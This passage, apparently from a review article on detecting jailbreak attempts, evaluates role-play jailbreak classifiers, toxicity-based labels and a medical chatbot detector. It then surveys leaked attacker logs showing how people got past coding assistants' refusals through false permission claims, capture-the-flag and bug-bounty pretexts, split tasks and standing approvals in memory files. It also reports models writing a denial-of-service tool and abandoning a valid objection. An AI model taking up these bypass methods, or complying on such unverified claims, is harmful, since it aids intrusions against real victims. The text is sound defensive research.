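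All these scores are for judging the model's replies. Johnson and Kagal also trained six kinds of classifier to predict from a role-play prompt alone whether it would succeed, and these did poorly. Successful and unsuccessful prompts had the same average similarity to the original ones, 0.77. *Generation, Detection, and Evaluation of Role-play based Jailbreak attacks*, Johnson's 2024 thesis on the same project, also concludes that most classifiers could not predict success from the prompt.

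The labels may partly explain the classifiers' failure. A prompt with a 5% chance of working on each harmful request would have a 54% chance of being labeled "successful" after 15 independent tries, so two copies of the same prompt could easily get opposite labels. The label also depends on the target model. GPT-4 rejected 78% of the role-play attacks, GPT-3.5 rejected 40%, and Google's Gemini Pro rejected 8%. The unsuccessful prompts were still jailbreak attempts, which an operator would want to catch. The classifiers' failure therefore doesn't show that role-play attempts are hard to tell from harmless messages.

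Labels based on outcome also depend on who or what judges the reply. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six common automatic judges and notes that they can disagree on whether a reply is a successful jailbreak. In a comparison in *JailMeter* (2026), the judging method from the benchmark HarmBench had 81% recall but only 53% precision, so nearly half of the replies it labeled as jailbroken were not. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues reviewed 40 replies that HarmBench's judge had counted as harmful and found that only 3 met their stricter standard of harm that someone could act on.

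### From test sets to real traffic

RoBERTa's score of 0.97 may also overstate how well it would perform on real traffic. One model produced the prompts behind the replies by imitating about 75 originals, and a classifier can learn that model's writing patterns along with the signs of a jailbreak.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this kind of shortcut matters. Fomin trained probes on 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts, and scored each probe by how often it ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt. On new prompts from the same collections, a probe on Meta's Llama 3.1 did so 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held each collection out of training in turn and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%. Many collections contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can get the right answer by recognising which collection a prompt came from.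 Another classifier identified the collection 96.6% of the time.

Fomin also tested Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. It caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, a category that includes role play. It wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. The new probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks but wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts.

Real users' messages cause more false alarms than curated test prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds of several detectors to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On real users' harmless prompts from ToxicChat, one detector, called MTK, then flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the protected model. When they reset the thresholds on real prompts to target a 1% false positive rate, none of the detectors that read the model's internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average across 12 types. These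 were published attacks by people who knew nothing about the detector, and the protected models were small and fairly old.

The best result for role play comes from *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. The researchers trained BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, on all but one type of jailbreak and tested it on the type left out. It caught 96% of character role-play prompts and 92% of ethical appeals, which resemble the other types least. This is a better test than splitting the prompts at random, but the researchers sorted most of the prompts into types with another classifier that was only somewhat more than 80% accurate, so some role-play prompts may have remained in the training data. Most of the prompts also came from Shen and colleagues' collection, whose jailbreak labels Piet and colleagues found too loose.

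Few tests check how often detectors flag harmless role play, and those that do tend to use invented examples. *SelfGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for prompts that combine images and text, reports a false positive rate of 6.9% on 218 harmless role-play prompts adapted from an existing test set, compared with 8.7% to 34% for three other detectors. SelfGuard's false positive rate rose to 18.4% on harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) describes the same weakness in text filters, which can flag a discussion of history because it contains a word like "bomb".

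*GuardrailAgent* (2026) asked a language model to write harmless role-play prompts, ten at a time. The example it gave the model to imitate featured a college admissions officer who faces severe consequences unless the chatbot helps identify applicants' race. Some reviewers would not consider that example harmless.

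## Whether a jailbreak can be recognised from its wording

Most of the detectors described so far were trained on collections of known jailbreak prompts, so they may miss an attempt that resembles nothing in the collection. A detector would depend less on such collections if jailbreak attempts shared some general feature, such as unusual length or an odd tone. Two studies of chat logs looked for such features and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Creo and colleagues compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations and found almost no difference in complexity. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, found that four ratings of a message's tone and relevance were enough to catch about 80% of attempts on a chatbot for medical students. Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies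 defined jailbreaks differently.

### Are jailbreaks more complex than ordinary chat?

Creo and colleagues used 2,224,629 conversations. Nearly 90% came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection of a million conversations with public chatbots. The rest came from a volunteer project, a discontinued website where people shared their ChatGPT conversations, and red-teaming events at the 2023 and 2024 DEF CON hacker conventions.

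The researchers used the toxicity rule described earlier to sort the conversations into 36,288 successful jailbreaks, 73,941 unsuccessful ones and 2,114,400 normal conversations. To save computing time, they took up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each collection, which left 103,981 to analyse. This gives the small collections much more weight than they would have in real traffic. The 2023 DEF CON set contains 0.3% of all the conversations but could make up as much as 6% of the sample.

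They calculated twelve measures of complexity for each message. The main ones are below.

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Length | Number of words |
| Word variety | Number of different words divided by the total number of words |
| Compressibility | How much a standard compression method shrinks the text (repetitive text shrinks more) |
| Predictability | How likely each word is, according to a small language model |
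| Tokens per byte | How many pieces a language model needs to represent the text, relative to its size |
| Word frequencies | How far the text departs from the usual pattern of a few very common words and many rare ones |
| Readability | Roughly the school grade a reader needs to have reached |
| Memory load | How many people, places and things a reader has to keep track of |
| Coherence | How much one turn has in common with a later one in words, names and sentence structure |

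With more than 250,000 user messages, almost any difference would be statistically significant, so Creo and colleagues relied on Cliff's delta, which measures the size of a difference. For length, delta is the probability that a randomly chosen successful jailbreak is longer than a randomly chosen normal conversation, minus the probability that it is shorter. It would be 1 if every jailbreak were longer than every normal conversation, and 0 if neither tended to be longer. They treat values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

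Across 36 comparisons, one for each pair of conversation types on each measure, the average delta was 0.016. Only three differences were larger than the cut-off, all of them between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The jailbreaks were longer (0.20), used less varied words (−0.18) and were more repetitive, judging by how well they compressed (−0.16). A delta of 0.20 means that a randomly chosen jailbreak is longer than a randomly chosen normal conversation about 60% of the time, so a detector that relied on length would do only slightly better than chance.

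Positive and negative differences cancel out in the average, so the standard deviation of 0.085 is better evidence that most of the differences were small. A third of the comparisons are between successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks, so they don't help an operator tell jailbreaks from ordinary chat.

The three larger differences may all come from length. Longer texts repeat more words, so word variety tends to fall as length rises, and repetition makes a text easier to compress. The difference in word variety can also reverse. *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (Hussain, Zhao and Vincent, 2025) found more varied vocabulary in model-written jailbreak prompts than in real health questions from WildChat (0.81 against 0.64), but its jailbreak prompts were shorter.

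Length also varied more between events than between jailbreaks and normal chat. Among the collections, Creo and colleagues found the largest differences between the two DEF CON events, with a delta of −0.45 for length and 0.39 for compression. They take this as a sign that complexity does not depend on whether users belong to a jailbreaking community. The difference in length also means that a detector's length threshold tuned on one event might fail at the next.

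Even a perfect match in complexity would not make jailbreaks hard to recognise. Text-matching software can find the Do Anything Now prompt even though it is in plain English. The study looked at one measure at a time, and a combination of weak signals can be stronger than any one alone. None of the measures captures what the user is asking for. A question about baking bread and one about building a bomb can have the same length, vocabulary and reading level.

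Creo and colleagues also conclude more broadly that ordinary users are "stuck" at a certain level of sophistication, so defenders don't face an endless arms race. They note that the complexity of WildChat users' messages barely changed between April 2023 and April 2024, even as the replies became less toxic. They also found that none of their measures followed a power law, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. However, the exponential and lognormal distributions they compared it with have no upper limit either, so the absence of a power law doesn't establish a ceiling. Message complexity is also a poor guide to the skill behind a jailbreak, because pasting a persona prompt from Reddit takes no skill, even though writing it may have taken a great deal.

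### Rude conversations and real attempts

A more basic problem is that the study's labels measure toxicity. For most of the collections, Creo and colleagues scored the text with Detoxify, a free filter from the content-moderation company Unitary, and counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. Unitary trained Detoxify on comments from Wikipedia and a news-commenting service. According to the documentation for *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, one of the Detoxify models, raters had to call a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion. That definition suits a comment section, but a chatbot user can ask for something dangerous without being rude.

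Detoxify also reacts strongly to single words. Detoxify's developers report in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.7% for toxicity, and that the score falls to 0.05% without the word "stupid". If a student typed that sentence to a chatbot, the study could classify the conversation as an unsuccessful jailbreak attempt, or as a successful one if the chatbot replied in the same tone.

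Language is another difficulty. Unitary recommends testing its multilingual model only on English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian, but about 13% of turns in WildChat are in Chinese.

The result also depends on the choice of filter. In *WildChat*, Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns at a lower threshold of 0.1, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% set off both. The two tools therefore agreed on about a third of the turns that either one flagged. The researchers checked some of the disputed turns by hand and found that most were toxic, so each tool must have missed many that the other caught. Creo and colleagues used OpenAI's scores for LMSYS-Chat-1M and Detoxify's for most of the rest, so "jailbreak" is defined slightly differently in their two largest collections.

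ToxicChat can be used to estimate how badly toxicity scores identify jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues took 10,166 prompts that users sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna in March and April 2023. Four researchers labelled them, with help from a filter that removed prompts very unlikely to be toxic. They judged 7.10% of the prompts to be toxic and 1.75% to be jailbreak attempts. They used half of the prompts to test existing filters.

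| Detector | Share of jailbreak attempts flagged | Share of flagged prompts that were toxic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 10.5% | 84.3% |
| Perspective, a filter from Google's Jigsaw | 1.2% | 90.9% |
| HateBERT | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 8.1% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa trained on the other half of ToxicChat | 83.5% | 75.9% |

HateBERT scored 60.5%, but the published figures imply that it flagged nearly nine in ten of the prompts. Flagging the same number at random would have caught more jailbreaks.

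The percentages also imply that the test half contained 86 jailbreak attempts and that OpenAI's tool flagged 9 of them, missing nearly 90%. It flagged about 51 prompts in total, so around 82% of those were not jailbreak attempts.

Errors on this scale could hide almost any difference between jailbreaks and normal chat. If the labels in the complexity study were about as accurate as OpenAI's tool was on ToxicChat, roughly 18% of the supposed jailbreaks and 1.5% of the supposedly normal conversations would be real attempts. Then even if every real attempt were longer than every other message, the measured delta for length would be only about 0.16, just above the cut-off for negligible, assuming that rude messages that aren't attempts have the same range of lengths as ordinary ones. The labels may be better or worse than this, since the study used a different filter for most collections and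 scored whole conversations. But its results mainly show that rude conversations are about as complex as polite ones, and it is still unclear whether jailbreak attempts are more complex than other messages.

The last row of the table is better evidence on whether jailbreaks can be recognised from their wording. After training on about 5,000 labelled prompts, RoBERTa flagged 83.5% of the jailbreak attempts from the prompts alone. Adding the model's replies did not help. A version that read both flagged 82.8%, and one that read only the replies flagged 54.4%. The 83.5% may be too high, because Lin and colleagues split the prompts at random. If someone sent the same persona prompt several times in those two weeks, copies could have ended up in both the training and test sets, and RoBERTa could have flagged the test copies by memorising the prompt.

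Labels based on intent can also cause problems. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of cases where a safety checker's verdicts differed from ToxicChat's labels. Many differed because the labels are based on what the user was trying to do, while the checker looked for a violation in the response. When the model refuses a jailbreak attempt, the response contains no violation.

### Four ratings in a medical training chatbot

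Nguyen and colleagues had a narrower task. They work on 2-Sigma, a University of Cincinnati training platform where a language model plays a patient and a medical student asks questions, examines the patient and makes a diagnosis. They define a jailbreak broadly, as a message in which a student's professionalism, relevance or ethical behaviour slips while the student tries to steer the model towards unsafe, inappropriate or off-task behaviour. Joking with the patient can qualify, and so can asking the model for the diagnosis, although a correct diagnosis poses little danger.

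The data consist of 158 conversations with 2,302 student messages, from the platform's first evaluation. Two people labelled each message as a jailbreak attempt or not. Six people also rated every message on four scales, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

The first of the detector's two layers replaces the human raters. For each scale, Nguyen and colleagues trained seven small language models to predict the average human rating from the text and kept the best one. The input was either the message alone or the conversation up to that point, because a remark may be distracting only in context.

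| Scale | Range | Best model | Variation in human ratings explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | unprofessional to appropriate (3 levels) | DistilBERT | 59% |
| Medical relevance | irrelevant to relevant (3 levels) | BERT | 60% |
| Ethical behaviour | dangerous to safe (5 levels) | BioBERT | 50% |
| Contextual distraction | highly distracting to not distracting (4 levels) | BioBERT | 61% |

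BioBERT is a version of BERT trained further on medical papers. The best models left 39% to 50% of the variation in the human ratings unexplained.

The second layer uses only the four predicted ratings, not the text itself, to classify a message as a jailbreak attempt or not. The researchers tried seven standard classifiers, including a random forest, which trains many decision trees on different samples of the data and combines their predictions. Because the decisions are based on the ratings, they are easier to inspect than those of a single large classifier. For example, a teacher can see that the detector flagged a message for its low relevance rating, and can disagree.

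Nguyen and colleagues trained both layers of the detector on 147 conversations and tested it on another 11. Messages from one conversation share a student, a patient and often a running joke. If they had split the messages at random, the detector could have learned some of these details in training and recognised them in the test. Splitting by conversation prevents this, although the same student may have taken part in more than one conversation.

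The random forest had the highest accuracy, 90%. Its precision was 74.63% and its recall 81.97%, from which the counts follow.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 50 | 11 | 61 |
| Other messages | 17 | 203 | 220 |

The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anything would have been right 78% of the time. The test included only 61 attempts, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. That range would be wider if it accounted for the messages coming from just 11 conversations. The classifiers performed about equally well, except for a single decision tree that did clearly worse. Logistic regression, a much simpler method than the random forest, caught two more attempts and raised five more false alarms.

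The detector had scored better in cross-validation, where the researchers repeatedly trained the second layer on four-fifths of the training messages and tested it on the rest. There the random forest reached 91% precision and 90% recall. Precision fell to 75% in the test because the test set had more harmless messages for every attempt. The detector did not become more likely to flag a harmless message, since its false positive rate was about 9% in cross-validation and 7.7% in the test. Attempts made up 22% of the test set, whereas the cross-validation figures are consistent with each other only if about half of the messages were attempts, either because students misbehaved that often or because the researchers had balanced the two groups.

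The fall in recall from 90% to 82% may be partly real. The rating models had trained on the same conversations that Nguyen and colleagues used for cross-validation, so the models' ratings were probably more accurate on those conversations than on new messages.

### The messages the detector got wrong

Some of the errors come from the first layer. When the researchers gave the random forest the human ratings instead of the predicted ones, it caught 55 of the 61 attempts and raised 14 false alarms. Better rating models could therefore catch perhaps five of the 11 missed attempts and avoid three of the 17 false alarms. Correcting the rest would require information that the four scales do not contain, or more consistent labels.

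Nguyen and colleagues examined messages that at least four of the seven classifiers got wrong. Some of the missed attempts were mild jokes, such as asking whether there were any clowns in the patient's family. Another was an instruction to listen to the patient's forehead, which sounds medical but makes no sense. A detector would need some medical knowledge to notice the problem.

Others were polite requests for the answer. A student who asks the model to reveal the diagnosis this way is professional, relevant and not at all distracting, but is still trying to get around the exercise. These messages are the closest to what people usually mean by a jailbreak. Like the toxicity labels in the complexity study, this method relies heavily on rudeness as a sign of a jailbreak, so a polite user can get past it.

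The false alarms included typing errors, unfinished sentences and friendly remarks such as "Good for you." Some messages combined a joke with a clinical question, and their ratings depended mostly on the joke. Doctors would set off fewer alarms if they never said anything friendly, but medical schools don't want to teach that behaviour.

Some of the labels were doubtful. The annotators had marked as a jailbreak a question about whether the patient often felt disoriented, which a doctor might well ask. They had not marked a message in which a student wrote in capitals about getting busy. If two careful people can't label such messages consistently, a detector trained on their labels can't be expected to either, and some of the decisions counted as its errors may be correct.

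Nguyen and colleagues suggest tracking risk over a whole conversation instead of judging each message separately. That might help with gradual attempts, but it gives classifiers a new shortcut, the length of the conversation. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) represented conversations as paths through a space in which texts with similar meanings lie close together, and tried to predict attacks from the shape of the path. Their classifiers were nearly perfect at first, largely because one of the features was the number of turns. After they removed that feature, a smaller but consistent signal remained. On a real service, a detector that relied mostly on the number of turns would flag long conversations even when they were harmless.

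### When attempts are rare

On 2-Sigma, about one in five test messages was a jailbreak attempt. Attempts are much less common on most services, so the detector's precision would be lower there. The table applies the random forest's error rates to 100,000 messages with different shares of attempts.

| Share of messages that are attempts | Attempts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
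| 22%, as in the 2-Sigma test | about 17,800 | about 6,050 | 75% |
| 1.75%, as in ToxicChat | about 1,430 | about 7,590 | 16% |
| 0.1%, or one in 1,000 | about 82 | about 7,700 | 1% |

In the last row, a reviewer who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 130 hours to find 82 attempts, and the detector would have missed 18 others. To raise precision to 50% without catching fewer attempts, the false positive rate would have to fall from 7.7% to about 0.08%, or one in 1,200 harmless messages. The 2-Sigma test, with only 220 harmless messages, was too small to measure a rate that low. Even a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate above 1%.

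A ranking score like the one Fomin used for probes would not show this fall in precision, because such scores do not depend on how common attacks are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deception, makes this point and recommends that researchers report precision for a range of plausible attack rates, since operators seldom know the true one.

It also suggests checking only the highest-stakes interactions. A bank might call a customer back before a large transfer but not check routine calls. Attacks then make up a larger share of the interactions the bank checks, and customers may tolerate more false alarms when a lot of money is involved. A chatbot operator could similarly apply a wording detector only to conversations about a few dangerous subjects. The gain would depend on how common jailbreak attempts are in those conversations, and on whether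 the operator can recognise the subject when the user disguises it.

Test sets can also overstate how often false alarms would occur in ordinary use, if researchers fill them with deliberately difficult harmless cases. This is less of a concern for the 2-Sigma messages, which came from real sessions. But moving that detector to a different kind of service would change both its error rates and the share of messages that are jailbreak attempts.

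### Services with one purpose and services with many

The 2-Sigma detector would not work for a general assistant at any threshold, because two of its four scales assume that the user should be examining a patient. A question about clowns in the family is a distraction in a medical interview, but it could be the start of a short story on a general assistant. In a sample of 1,000 conversations from *WildChat*, 61.9% of the opening messages asked for creative writing or similar help, 13.6% for analysis or an explanation of a decision, 6.7% for help with code, 6.3% for facts and 6.1% for mathematics. Nearly all of these requests would count as irrelevant on 2-Sigma.

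The operator of a narrow service knows what its users came to do, so it can treat any departure from that as a warning sign without working out what the user wants instead. If the detector wrongly flags a friendly remark, the software can remind the student to return to the patient, which does little harm. A general assistant would be unusable if it responded to every change of subject with a reminder.

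A company that builds a product on a rented model can check whether a message fits the product's purpose. The model's developer can't, because it receives requests for everything from recipes to contracts through the same interface and has no single task to compare them with. If a user asks a cookery app's chatbot to play an unrestricted AI, the chatbot can decline because the request is unrelated to cooking, without having to judge the user's intent.

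A request that fits a service's subject can still be dangerous. For example, someone planning to poison a relative might politely ask a pharmacy's chatbot how much of a common painkiller would be fatal.

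## Attackers who told the model they had permission

Polite requests that fit a service's subject are especially hard to judge in computer security, because breaking into systems is a legitimate job for many people. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks, and some run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. A tester and a criminal need the same tools and can ask for them in the same words. The tester has the owner's permission, but the only evidence of it in the conversation is usually the user's own claim.

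### Prompt logs from criminals' own computers

In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published a study of attackers' prompt logs. The logs came from Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. These tools can read files, write code and run commands on the user's computer, where they also save a record of each session. Nick Biasini of Talos said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that the attackers had exposed the files online through their own security mistakes.

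Along with the conversations, Talos often recovered the tools the attackers had built and some of the data they had stolen. The researchers could therefore compare what a user told the model with what the user was doing, which is rarely possible with public chat logs. For one French-speaking attacker, however, Talos found instruction files, tools and output but no conversation.

Talos concluded that the models' safety rules gave little protection. It found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Most of the time the user claimed to have permission and the model complied, regardless of the product. But Talos does not report how many attempts the logs contain or how many the models refused, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

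Logs like these also over-represent attempts that worked. Suppose 100 criminals try a coding assistant. It refuses to help 80 of them, who give up after one session, and helps the other 20, who go on to hold 40 sessions each. If every session has the same chance of leaking, about 91% of the leaked sessions will come from the 20 it helped. The logs also leave out criminals who protect their files, and those criminals may use subtler methods. The logs are therefore good evidence that simple claims can work, but a poor basis for estimating how often they do.

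Biasini told Axios that companies should not trust the models' safeguards and should build their own. That advice may be sound, but Cisco also sells security products and stands to gain if companies follow it.

### How the attackers presented their requests

Claiming to own the target was one of the most common methods. Talos describes 64 sessions in which a Brazilian Portuguese speaker tested online shops, healthcare sites and other web services. Some of this looked like real consultancy work. The assistant refused to run one exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and it declined to help with a fake personnel form for collecting passwords. In other sessions, the user briefly claimed to own the site or server, and password attacks and attempts to get around a firewall followed shortly after.

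Other users said the work was part of a capture-the-flag contest, in which people break into practice systems that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. A Chinese speaker repeatedly made this claim, although the targets seem to have been live services, including platforms that stream surveillance cameras. Over two sessions, the assistant took more than 4,200 actions and found camera recordings that it could open without an account.

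Claims about bug bounties were sometimes true. One user's instruction file listed the systems a real programme had opened to testing, the domains that were off limits and the kinds of weakness the programme excluded. The assistant helped without objecting, and Talos thought the user was probably a legitimate researcher. When requests were vaguer, models often asked for proof, such as a link to the programme or a written agreement. One model offered to confirm weaknesses by reading data but refused to change anything on a live system. At other times, models helped once the user simply repeated that the work was for a bug bounty.

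A genuine bug bounty hunter may also be an attacker, so proof of membership in a bounty programme does not rule out misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into.

Attackers can also divide a task so that they don't have to lie. Some spread risky work across several sessions and files, so each request covered only a small, harmless-looking part. According to Axios, some started a new session halfway through a task. The model then has no record of what the earlier parts were for.

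The most developed example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran hacking campaigns over several months without human help and broke into systems mainly in Southeast Asia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* credits the security company Oasis Security with the detailed analysis. The people behind Hephaestus wrote 15 playbooks for separate stages and divided the work among more than a dozen agents, each a model with its own role and instructions, so that no agent had the whole objective. The instructions also used neutral verbs in place of openly hostile ones, so a filter that looks for attack vocabulary would have found little. Talos saw almost no sign that the models refused.

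Some users saved a claim of permission and reused it across sessions. Coding assistants can keep notes in memory or instruction files, which the software loads at the start of each session. One fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, used these notes to claim to be a penetration tester, state that every target was approved in advance, and tell the model not to refuse or ask about intentions.

The French speaker relied on another kind of advance approval. Coding assistants often ask the user before running a command, and this user had already approved 121 types of command, including some that checked whether login credentials worked. Programmers keep such lists for convenience, but a list shows only that the user agreed to run the commands. Testing stolen credentials requires their owners' consent.

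Refusals did not always stop the attacker. A Spanish speaker who gave an agent the persona of a criminal hacker spent a long time trying to get one model to attack apps on Telegram. When it kept refusing, the user switched to an uncensored model, which complied. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

### Two claims and how the models responded

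One of Talos's most detailed cases concerns a user who wanted a tool for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many devices flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. The user claimed to be testing protection they had developed for home networks against such attacks. The model asked about the targets, accepted the explanation after some discussion, and wrote the tool.

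The user then complained that bots were not connecting properly and that the program was too large for the server. The user soon mentioned Android TVs and later asked the model to remove the authentication. The model then began to object, and Talos thinks this was probably because of the number of devices connecting. The user answered that the devices were virtual machines (simulated computers) and that their addresses were only meant to imitate real traffic. The model continued to object, but it had already supplied the basic tool. Talos believes the user already controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs.

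The first claim was plausible, since people do test their own defences. Security professionals also call such tests "attacks", so the user's habit of using that word is weaker evidence than Talos suggests. The televisions were a much better clue, because testing protection for a home network does not require more than a few of them. But the code already existed when they came up. The model's later refusals still made the tool harder to fix, because the user understood little about programming and depended on the model for repairs.

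In the second case, a bulk mailer wanted to find out which of tens of millions of old email addresses still worked. The system the model helped build sent each address a real message about a privacy policy or an account update from a site called Tubely. It recorded which messages arrived and used an invisible image to record which ones people opened.

When the user asked whether this was legal, the model distinguished between a company checking its own subscribers' addresses and a company writing to people on unrelated lists. It pointed out that customers of the online grocer BigBasket, who made up one of the lists, had never signed up to Tubely. It called the messages "cold outreach dressed as transactional mail" and close to phishing. When the user disputed the legal argument, the model partly conceded but noted that CAN-SPAM, the US law on commercial email, still bans deceptive headers,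 and that the recipients had no accounts to update.

The user then claimed to have once had about 50 million people on Tubely. The model reversed its position and concluded that the recipients were Tubely users, that the subject lines were accurate and that "the ethical question evaporates". It explained away the evidence against the claim by suggesting that "bigbasket" and the other list names were just labels that the company's staff had given to batches of exported data. The user had never said so, and elsewhere had described the lists as separate audiences, including 20 million BigBasket shoppers.

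The model's first objection was correct, and the new claim did not resolve it. Even if Tubely once had 50 million members, that would not show that the people on a grocer's list were among them. Talos also found blog and forum posts from 2009 to 2011 in which people complained that Tubely asked new members for their email passwords and then sent invitations to everyone in their address books. Many of the "people in Tubely" may therefore never have joined.

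The model needed different information in each case. When it wrote the denial-of-service tool, apparently nothing in the conversation clearly contradicted the user. In the mailing list case, the material the model had been discussing already contradicted the user, so a second model that checked each new claim against the rest of the conversation might have caught the contradiction.

### What Google saw in Gemini's traffic

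Google runs Gemini, so it can examine how people use it without relying on logs leaked by criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a China-linked group that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The group then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, and Gemini provided information that could help exploit the system. The group later opened many of its requests with the same pretext, including some about phishing and web shells, which are small programs for controlling a web server remotely.

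The model also refused requests from TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state group, which then posed as a student working on a final university project or as the author of a paper on cybersecurity. The group once pasted in a script containing its control server's address and an encryption key. Google used these details to disrupt the wider campaign, which a refusal alone could not have done.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 includes another Chinese group, APT31, which posed as a security researcher trying out a tool and directed Gemini to analyse test results for specific American targets. A third Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week but did not get it to build anything that broke Google's rules. UNC795 is a useful counterexample to the Talos logs, which are less likely to include persistent attackers who fail.

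The same report describes malware called HONESTCUE, which automatically sends Gemini requests for short programs, such as one that downloads and runs a file. The requests make no claim of permission. Ordinary software installers also download and run files, and Google accepts that people would be unlikely to call the prompt malicious unless they knew it came from malware.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 reports that the group UNC2814 told Gemini it was a security expert, reversing the usual pretext in which the attacker claims to be one. This is also role manipulation, but it resembles a harmless instruction, since programmers often ask a model to act as an experienced reviewer. Another group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws. A single prompt of this kind would look like routine research, and the volume becomes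 apparent only when someone examines the account.

By September, the emphasis in reports had moved to agents. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, summarises a report of attackers who gave a coding chatbot one prompt and a set of agent instructions, then used it to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. CyberInsider adds that instruction files served as playbooks, which let the agents fix errors and change internet addresses without constant human help. Google had not seen attackers use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in real targets without any human involvement. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2026 describes a continuing move from simple prompting to multi-agent systems. An attacker running such a system may state the false claim of permission once, in a file, and never type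 it into a chat.

Throughout the year, Google generally responded by disabling the accounts and projects it had linked to attackers and using what it learned to update its classifiers and Gemini. The reports of November 2025, February and May do not give success rates from before and after these updates. Later groups still tried similar pretexts, which shows that attackers thought them worth trying, but not whether they still worked.

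Google's evidence also has a selection effect, because it covers only attackers whom Google recognised and cases it chose to publish. Many of these attackers belonged to groups that Google was already tracking for other reasons. The evidence excludes anyone who deceived both Gemini and Google's investigators.

### Looking beyond the single message

A detector that reads one message at a time cannot tell a true claim of authorisation from a false one with the same wording, no matter how much it is trained. Google acknowledges this problem with the competition prompts, which would have been harmless if a real contestant had sent them. A detector that blocks everyone who makes such a claim will also block those who are telling the truth. Tasks split across several messages are even harder to detect, because each message may be harmless on its own.

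The evidence that could separate these users from honest ones is often somewhere else in the session or account.

| What the user does | Where better evidence may be |
|---|---|
| Claims to own the target | Earlier messages that describe the target as someone else's |
| Calls the work a competition or bug bounty | The targets themselves, which may be live services outside any contest or programme |
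| Divides the task | Other sessions whose parts fit together into one attack |
| Stores a standing approval | The instruction file, especially if it approves every possible target |
| Uses neutral wording | The commands that the assistant runs and the results it gets back |

A real testing agreement normally limits what the tester may attack, as the legitimate bounty hunter's memory file did. The fraudster's file approved all targets and forbade refusals, which is suspicious even before the user asks for anything. The operator's software could check for this at the start of a session, since the assistant has to send the file's instructions to the model. A careful attacker could still write a false file with convincing limits.

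Reviewing a whole account also lets an operator combine weak signs. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as other customers to show each of five signs, such as asking how to hide a program from antivirus software. An account with one sign has about a 0.3% chance of belonging to an attacker. If the signs are independent, an account with all five has about a 20% chance, which might justify human review.

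However, this calculation makes the detector look better than it is. The signs are unlikely to be independent, because a penetration tester may show all five in an ordinary week. An attacker may be no more likely than other security professionals to show any of them, in which case the fifth sign adds nothing to the first. Contradictions are more useful. In the Brazilian sessions, for example, the user acknowledged that a shared server did not belong to the company under test, but later had the assistant test passwords on it.

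Even a complete log may not show whether a user had permission. For much of the bug bounty and testing work, Talos found it hard to tell whether the users had a client or had invented one to persuade the model, even though its researchers could read the files at leisure. An operator can ask for documents or contact the supposed client, but that takes time, and most users will not be attackers.

The best public evidence on reviewing whole accounts comes from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study matched each account's behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on its activity in Anthropic's chatbot, Claude Code and API.

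The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk, with a correlation of only 0.27. One spying campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Unlike those accounts, the campaign used an agent that carried out a series of steps with little human direction, from scanning networks to stealing passwords and moving between machines. A detector that counted suspicious requests would have missed this difference, which depends on how one step leads to the next.

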